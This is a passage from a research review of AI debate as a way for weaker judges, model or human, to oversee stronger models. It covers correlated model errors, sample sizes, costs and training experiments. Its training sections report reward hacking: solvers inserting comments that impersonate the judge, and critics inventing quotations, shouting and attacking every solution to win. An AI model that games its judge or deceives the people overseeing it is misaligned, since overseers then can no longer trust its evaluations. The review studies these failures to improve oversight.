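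A commenter on LessWrong objected that this measure could favour debate and asked for plain accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) supplied it in the discussion of their forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives both measures and how often each model solved the problems by itself.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
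|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant | 1.3 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant | 0.6 points, not significant |

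The commenter had a point about the size of the effect, which is smaller when measured by accuracy, but the same three pairs benefit on either measure. The 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In mathematics, which the researchers added in June 2026, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss, with no significant change for the smaller Qwen pair.

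Kenton and colleagues had mostly failed to find such gains when nothing was hidden from the judge and the consultant was free to choose its answer, as was the case here. Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between their successes and failures to the critic. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two failed pairs on code, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better. The results rule out a more popular explanation, that debate works because models are better at checking solutions than at finding them, since that was true of the debaters in all five pairs.

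The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues had transcripts reviewed for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, where it tended to only summarise the critic's objection. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so these five pairs cannot show which condition matters more.

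The judges in the three successful pairs may have been mostly copying their critics. With a critic, each judge scored within three points of the critic's own score, about what it would have scored by copying. In their June post, the researchers report that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and they call the judge's behavior "likely just rubber stamping". The high rates of checking do not contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

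A judge that copies a well-meaning critic gets better answers, but it is not supervising much. The imaginary OpenTrust protocol had the same flaw. In these experiments the critic had no reason to mislead the judge. The commenter who asked about accuracy, who had worked on earlier debate studies, said the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". *When does debate help a weak judge?* accepts that the format is not adversarial, and its authors want to test it under training. Another forum post, *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, gives some idea of what training might do. It pairs newer debaters, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with weaker judges, and reports that selecting the best of ten outputs already leads debaters to exploit the judge in some cases.

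Rebuttals made little difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, so the benefit came from the single critique. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round worked as well as three. Model judges have therefore yet to show much benefit from the back-and-forth that the original debate proposal relied on to expose lies. Either the exchange is less useful than Irving and colleagues hoped, or these judges cannot follow a dispute as it narrows, and an experiment with only model judges cannot determine which.

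### What a weaker model shares with its debaters

Unlike a human judge, a weaker model learned from much the same kind of text as the model it judges, through similar training and often at the same company. It may therefore share that model's gaps in knowledge, habits of style and tendency to find certain wrong answers convincing.

There is good evidence that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

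Some of this agreement is not specific to language models, since certain wrong answers are tempting to people too. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often models share errors with people, which is the comparison that matters here. They do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other far more than people's do.

Suppose a strong model gets 200 of 1,000 two-option questions wrong, and its judge, working alone, would get 40% of the questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the judge would disagree with 120 of the strong model's 200 mistakes, and each disagreement is a reason to look more closely. If the judge shares 80% of those mistakes, it would disagree with only 40. A person who is no more accurate than the model judge, but whose errors are unrelated to the strong model's, would have three times as many chances to catch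 the strong model's mistakes. An experiment with the model judge would therefore make oversight look harder than it is for people.

Debates with assigned answers probably hide part of this problem. Kenton and colleagues usually drew the wrong answer at random, so it was often not the one both models would have been likely to choose. When a strong model chooses its own answer, as it would in real use, its mistakes are the ones a similar judge is most likely to share.

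*Great Models Think Alike* gives a sense of how this affects verdicts. For this study, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. They measured how similar two models are with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means that they are no more alike than chance would make them. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge, for example, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model was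 ahead by 51% to 41%.

Shared style is less of a problem in debate than shared errors. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability suggested, and they wondered whether judges prefer text from their own family of models. Such a preference would cancel out when a model debates a copy of itself, because both sides write alike, but not in the tournaments between different models that produce debaters' ratings.

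Training experiments support the same conclusion as the judging experiments. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. This relationship remained, but was much weaker, once they controlled for the difference in accuracy. A supervisor who knows different things can apparently contribute something that a smaller version of the same system cannot. People differ from language models more than language models differ from each other, so people may be better supervisors than their test scores suggest.

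The analogy between weaker models and human judges may also get worse with time. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose. Newer pairs of judges and debaters would therefore share more blind spots than the pairs of 2024. This is a flaw in the experiments and also a direct safety problem for plans in which models supervise other models.

The similarity could also make debate look better than it is. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that a judge may follow arguments more easily when they come from its own family of models, an advantage that a person would not have. The same reader suggested that the judge and debaters might share blind spots, which the researchers thought more likely. They said they would test judges from other families. The 2024 results hint faintly at shared blind spots. On tasks without an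 article, GPT-3.5 was the only judge from a different company than the debaters and the only one to gain significantly from debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0, a judge of similar ability, did not. But their p-values, 0.037 and 0.1, are too close together to support much of a conclusion.

Researchers therefore don't know how much, or even in which direction, to adjust a model judge's results to predict how people would do. Goel and colleagues worked with multiple-choice answers and say that studying similarity in debate will require a measure that works on free text. A more direct check is to have people and models judge the same debates. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 and found that the debates helped people but had mixed results for weaker models.

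## Cost, sample size and training runs

Researchers use model judges despite the uncertainty about them because human judges are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues gave lower cost and faster iteration as their reasons in 2024. Experiments need many judgments to measure small differences in accuracy. Training also needs many, because a debater that learns by trial and error needs a verdict on every attempt.

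### How many judgments an experiment needs

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time under one protocol, and researchers hope another protocol will raise this to 70%. Even if it does, a small experiment can miss the improvement by bad luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). If every judgment is independent of the others, each protocol needs about

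$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

judgments. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ for the 5% risk and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for 80% power. For a rise from 60% to 70%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 353.$$

For a rise from 60% to 65%, the answer is about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

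Human studies have rarely been this large. Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates between people with 96 consultancies and measured accuracies of 84% and 74%, respectively. If those were the true accuracies, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

The formula applies to independent judgments. Several judgments on one question are not independent, because a hard question tends to mislead everyone. Ought's 2,722 judgments, for instance, covered only 51 claim trees. Reading tests have the same problem, since they often ask many questions about each passage. When Miller (2024) allowed for this on one such test in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the margin of error tripled.

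Asking a model for more verdicts on the same questions therefore helps only up to a point. If researchers collect $K$ verdicts on each of $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ how much verdicts on the same question vary by chance. More verdicts per question reduce only the second term. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

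In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls in the largest model-only study, but used 128 questions per task. If their questions varied as much as those in Miller's example, they could not reliably detect a difference of less than about eight points on a single task, however many times they repeated the calls. Pooling tasks or adding questions would help.

Models have a statistical advantage over human judges because they retain nothing between calls. Researchers can give the same model every question under both protocols and compare the verdicts question by question, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. If the paired verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the number of judgments needed per protocol falls from 353 to about 177. A person who has judged a question once cannot judge it afresh under another protocol. Researchers can still pair human verdicts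 by giving each question to two people, but differences between the people add noise.

### What the judgments cost

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 took about 11 minutes per debate. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of machine persuasion, reports a cost of $0.00449 for a model's part in a whole debate. That covered about 20,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 2,400 output tokens.

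A rough comparison needs several more assumptions:

- Human judges earn $15 an hour, so each judgment costs $2.75. This is an assumed round figure that leaves out recruitment, screening and platform fees.
- A cheap model costs $0.0045 per verdict, the early-2025 price of a whole debate in *Tailored Truths*. A verdict usually needs fewer tokens, so this is probably too high for the same model.
- An expensive model costs 100 times as much, or $0.45 per verdict. This multiple is also assumed.
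- The debates already exist, every judgment is independent, and nobody pairs the verdicts.

| Aim | Judgments | Human hours | Human judges | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 60% to 70% | 706 | 129 | $1,940 | $3 | $320 |
| Detect a rise from 60% to 65% | 2,936 | 538 | $8,070 | $13 | $1,320 |
| Compare three protocols on nine tasks, with enough judgments to detect a rise from 60% to 65% on each | 39,636 | 7,270 | $109,000 | $180 | $17,800 |

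Pay can be much higher than this. Recchia and colleagues offered some freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer, on top of basic pay, for about 20 minutes' work. At 73% accuracy, the bonus alone averages about $11 per judgment, four times the figure in the table.

Even so, many research groups could afford the human judgments for a single comparison, so cost alone does not explain why a study with one main question would use no people. Cost is a much stronger explanation for studies that test many tasks and protocols, or that researchers expect to repeat whenever a new model appears.

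Time and organisation may matter more than pay. Michael and colleagues collected as much data over several months as their software team and people's availability allowed, and the mix of debaters changed during that time. A team with model judges can rerun everything in the same week with the same participants.

### Why training is different

In reinforcement learning, the model changes slightly after each reward and then tries again. Developers who use human ratings usually collect them in batches outside the training run. Elasky and colleagues point out that this delays training and that the ratings increasingly reflect an earlier version of the model.

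The attempts to be judged are also getting longer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fast human judgments "hopelessly impractical" when one attempt can run to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens once, at three-quarters of a word per token.

They expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, which would make the model judge the actual supervisor rather than a stand-in for a person. People would write the rules of debate, audit the results and improve the protocol.

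### Training debaters on stories

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt with models based on Claude 2. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In earlier work at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other one. The self-play reward for defending answer A was

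$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the judge's raw scores for the two answers and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities they imply. The other side received $-r_A$. If the judge was 80% sure of answer A, one side got about 1.39 and the other about −1.39.

The researchers then trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions but without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge was not just guessing better from the questions.

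The debaters' strength had no clear link to the judge's accuracy. The judge's improvement had depended on an answer key. The judge also did much worse when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was stronger than its opponent.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a link between training models to win debates and judge accuracy. They first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate transcripts from the earlier studies by Michael and by Khan. The model then debated copies of itself. At each of its two turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, so there were four endings. The training favoured speeches that led the judge to be more confident in the debater's side.

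The researchers did this from both sides of 1,252 questions, in two iterations, which required about

$$1{,}252 \times 2 \times 4 \times 2 \approx 20{,}000$$

verdicts. At 11 minutes each, human judges would have needed about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $55,000. The second iteration also could not have started until people had finished judging the first. This was a small training run by the standards of the industry.

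People still had some influence on the rewards, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. The original debate proposal had recommended such a judge. Without that training, GPT-4-Turbo sided 72% of the time with the consultant, who was right only half the time.

After self-play, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Training also helped consultants win the judge's approval more often, 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

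The trained judge and an untrained GPT-4o largely agreed on which versions of the debater were most persuasive, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit one judge's peculiarities, and having an opponent may have made the debaters less likely to do this.

The p-value reported for the four-point rise is below one in a million, but the test set contained only 433 questions, and 4% of those is about 17. If 17 verdicts had changed, all from wrong to right, the p-value would be about one in 65,000. The calculation must therefore include several verdicts on the same questions, and it is sound only if it accounts for the repetition.

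### Training against a fixed judge in mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the DeepMind work in a paper with the same title as the post. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. It answered a competition-style mathematics problem as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and did not change during training.

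The judge gave eight verdicts on each attempt, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the solver faced the judge without a critic. For an approximate upper limit, the researchers also trained a solver with verified rewards, where a program checked the final answer instead of the judge.

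| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and verified rewards:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

This percentage is imprecise because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that figure were one point higher, and 57% if it were one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

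The solver's behavior after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. In the baseline, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver stayed near its peak accuracy. Developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

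#### Keeping the critic short

Debate worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though the critic could still reason privately at any length.

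Even with the 100-word limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for a catastrophic flaw. By the end of training, instructions to be honest made no difference, because attacking every solution earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The limit may also leave a critic unable to explain a subtle error.

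They also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The critic then invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the replies were also poor and included accusations against the critic in capital letters. This improvement is an exception to the earlier finding that model judges gain little from rebuttals, and it appeared only with the weakened judge.

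#### A second experiment with a different outcome

In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They compared debate with a solver-only baseline and with verified rewards. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

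The results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, solutions improved and the critic tried to win by methods other than good mathematics. The Google DeepMind team's critic also overwhelmed the judge until the team limited the length of its output.

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of its problems, and the solutions were easy to judge, so better mathematics could earn little extra reward and persuasion was the main way left to improve. To make room for learning, Wells and colleagues restricted how long their model could reason. The DeepMind team used harder problems, where both debaters could still earn rewards by getting better at mathematics, and restricted what the critic could say rather than how long it could think. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments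 also differed in their models and training methods, and neither team varied the possible causes one at a time.

Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on the purpose of debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, whose job is to argue as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as the solver improves. But if people use debates to decide which answers to trust, a critic that can persuade the judge to reject correct answers is a serious failure.

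Rewards that look right in theory may not prevent such problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate with rewards carefully matched to the theory, but still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

### What more verdicts cannot correct

Sampling error is the difference between a measured result and the result researchers would get with unlimited questions and verdicts. More model judgments reduce it, though often by less than the number of verdicts suggests, because model judges make many of the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges provide about as much information as

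$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With $\rho = 0$ this is $n$, and with $\rho = 1$ it is a single judge.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even with more models added, a panel with the same average correlation could never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, but the comparison favours them because other people's answers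 defined what was correct.

The loss can be greater with more capable models, which tend to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten judges built from five small models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate but provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

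Researchers who treat votes on the same test item as independent can find differences that the evidence does not support. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of one set of simulated comparisons when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in 52% when they counted each test item once. An experiment that puts 35 questions to ten judges like theirs collects 350 votes, but only as much information as about 123 independent judgments.

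Repeated verdicts from one model are even less like verdicts from independent judges. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, collecting eight verdicts per attempt reduced random variation in the reward, but all eight came from one judge and shared its weaknesses. The baseline solver also received eight verdicts per attempt and still learned to fool the judge.

Substitution error comes from using the wrong kind of judge. It is the difference between the result with model judges and the result with people, if researchers could measure both perfectly. If $b$ is the size of this difference and $v/n$ is the variance due to sampling, then the expected squared error of a model-only study, as an estimate of the human result, is

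$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

More model verdicts reduce $v/n$ but leave $b^2$ unchanged.

In Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with their model judge and by ten points with people. If both figures are exactly right, $b$ is 12 points. An experiment with 100 independent model verdicts per protocol would then typically give a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 35 points, which includes the human result. With 10,000 verdicts per protocol, the interval would narrow to about 21 to 23 points and exclude the human result.

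A small human study can therefore predict how people would judge better than a very large model-only one. With a substitution error of 12 points, about 20 independent human judgments per protocol would, on average, come as close to the human result as unlimited model judgments. With an error of five points, it would take about 110 human judgments, and with an error of two points, about 700. The 507 human decisions that Carro and colleagues collected may be more informative for this purpose than their 75,000 model decisions.

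Substitution error arises only when a model judge stands in for a person. It does not affect experiments on using older models to supervise the training of newer ones, but those experiments are weaker evidence about human supervision, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiments.

Measuring the substitution error requires about as many human judgments as an ordinary human experiment. Suppose debate raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but a large model-only study finds that it doesn't help. To have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point discrepancy, researchers would need the same 353 human judgments per protocol, however many model judgments they already had.

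## Where human and model judges reach different results

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge the same debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which allows a direct check for substitution error. Their finding that debate helps people holds up fairly well, but their finding that it does not help weaker models depends heavily on the method of comparison.

### Ten technologies and a false belief about each

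The debates covered ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that the government funded research into such flights and then gave up. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt the first statement and find the second more consistent with that belief.

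Participants first chose between the two general statements, which sorted them into roughly equal groups with true and false beliefs. They then chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate about them, and chose again. Comparing their choices before and after the debate shows how much of a judge's final accuracy came from the debate and how much from the judge's prior beliefs. The judge could see everything the debaters wrote.

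The answer key is weak because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no domain expert checked them. A specialist might well dispute one of the "true" general statements, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

The team recruited about 690 people online and kept 507. Most of those excluded had failed an attention check or finished too quickly, so the human results come from fairly attentive readers.

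### People and models after the same debates

Only 92 people took part in the main debate condition. The number who chose the correct statement rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) after it (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and the number of correct answers fell from 41 to 39. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debate.

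The two groups started at different accuracies, 41.3% and 51.3%, which may make the gain from debate look larger than it is, because a lower starting point leaves more wrong answers to correct. Final accuracy differed by nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance with so few people.

It helps to look at how often judges changed their minds. Let $s$ be the share of judges who are right before the debate, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and $l$ the share of right answers that judges abandon. Final accuracy is then

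$$s(1-l) + (1-s)\,c.$$

After consultancy, people were about as likely to abandon a right answer (18 of 41) as to correct a wrong one (16 of 39). After a debate, they corrected 35% of wrong answers and abandoned only 11% of right ones. This difference is too large to attribute to low initial accuracy.

The same calculation for five commercial models, judging without any assigned belief, gives the following:

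| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
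| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

GPT-5.2's gain of about a dozen verdicts is the only statistically significant change among the models (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's drop, also about a dozen verdicts, is just short of significance (p = 0.068).

The models already knew most of the answers, so they had few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. None of them abandoned right answers more often than people did, and three corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. Suppose people had started at 85% and changed their minds at the same rates as in the experiment. They would have ended at

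$$0.85 \times 0.895 + 0.15 \times 0.352 \approx 0.81,$$

and debate would have appeared to harm them. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41.3%, its rates would have taken it to about 47%, a modest improvement.

These are illustrations, because a well-informed model probably gets different questions wrong than the public does, so the rates would change. Claude Sonnet 4 may be worse than people at recognising its mistakes, but 5 of 28 is too small a sample to establish this. The table rules out the simplest reading of the paper's title, since GPT-5.2 did better than people in both columns.

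### Models with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. To bring the models' starting accuracy down to about 50%, they instructed half of the model judges to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. Three of the five models gained almost nothing from debate. GPT-4o rose significantly, from 53.8% to 60.9%, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. The 92 human judges gained 16 points. With so few people, chance could explain why they gained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is less likely to explain the difference from Claude Sonnet 4, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%.

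Unlike the human judges, Claude Sonnet 4 was pushed by debate further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it was given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it was given the false one. Among people who held a false belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

The human judges believed what they said, whereas the models were following a prompt. It told them to respond "authentically" from the assigned perspective without relying on general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept its false belief may have judged the debate poorly, or it may have been following the instruction to keep to its assigned perspective. The models were also more consistent with their assigned beliefs than people were with their own. Before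 the debate, the models' specific answers matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

The models either knew most of the answers or were playing a role, and neither condition puts a model in the position of an uninformed person trying to find the truth.

Three small open models failed for a different reason. Without assigned beliefs, all three became less accurate after debate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments had a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second, so a study that used only one order would have concluded that debate either worked very well or failed badly. Claude Sonnet 4 had no significant preference for either position.

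Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best with an intermediate capability gap between judge and debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 might be too close to the debaters, and the open models too weak to evaluate their arguments. This does not easily explain the human result, since people presumably had the widest gap and gained the most. People and models would also have to differ in some other way, such as how much practice they have at weighing two sides.

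#### The claim about related questions

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same technology. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. The paper says that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, but the p-value is 1.0 after correction. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so the later ones may have been easier.

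Carro and colleagues also note that final accuracy was nearly the same as when people answered about the statement under debate. But the groups were so small that the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. This experiment did not establish transfer, though it remains possible.

The study gives moderately good evidence that debate helps lay readers on questions of this type, and good evidence that researchers cannot predict one judge's response from another's. It does not show that being human made the difference. A larger gain also does not mean better judgment, since the commercial models without assigned beliefs finished between 79% and 96%, far above the people. Supervisors need help with questions they cannot already answer, and these models faced few of them.

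### Groups of judges

Oversight can rely on more than one person. AISI's open research questions include pooling several people's judgments and weighting them by confidence, both of which Carro and colleagues tested.

The voting results reuse judgments from 216 people who had already judged debates, sorted into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant, but they do not independently confirm the main result, because they come partly from the same people. After the debate, weighted voting was correct for only two more groups than majority voting, 47 instead of 45.

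Much of the level reached after the debate follows from voting itself. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, individuals were right about 58.6% of the time after reading a debate. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

$$3(0.586)^2 - 2(0.586)^3 \approx 0.63.$$

People's verdicts after a debate were right more often when they were confident. In a pooled sample, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

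In one experiment, discussing a debate with others did not measurably improve people's accuracy. The 127 participants read a debate, then met in online rooms of two to four with a coordinator for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, though this was not significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their confidence still rose by five points. When people instead discussed the debate with two model judges, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not significant.

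Groups of models did worse, partly because of how the researchers put them together. Each panel had three or seven judges with assigned beliefs, and in half of the panels, judges assigned the false belief outnumbered the others by one. The models mostly answered according to their assigned beliefs, so the majority would be right about half the time, whatever the size of the panel. The accuracy of majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% after a debate, and seven copies did not do significantly better.

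Copies of one model also tended to conform when they discussed a question. In panels of three, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the researchers required agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Scoring may explain some of that fall, because the researchers counted the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong.

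Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This is the study's strongest evidence that diversity helps model judges. But each judge in a mixed panel also had an invented demographic profile, so the improvement could come from the profiles, the different models or both.

Weighting votes by confidence is riskier with these models than with people. The models were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were correct, so judges assigned a false belief were less confident when they were right.

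### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, compared human and model judges whose beliefs might mislead them. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics. They assessed specific claims, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

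Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate outperformed consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views and by five points among sceptics, though the second difference was not statistically significant. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time.

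The two studies therefore agree about people. They differ in topic, debaters and format, which makes the agreement more persuasive than either result alone.

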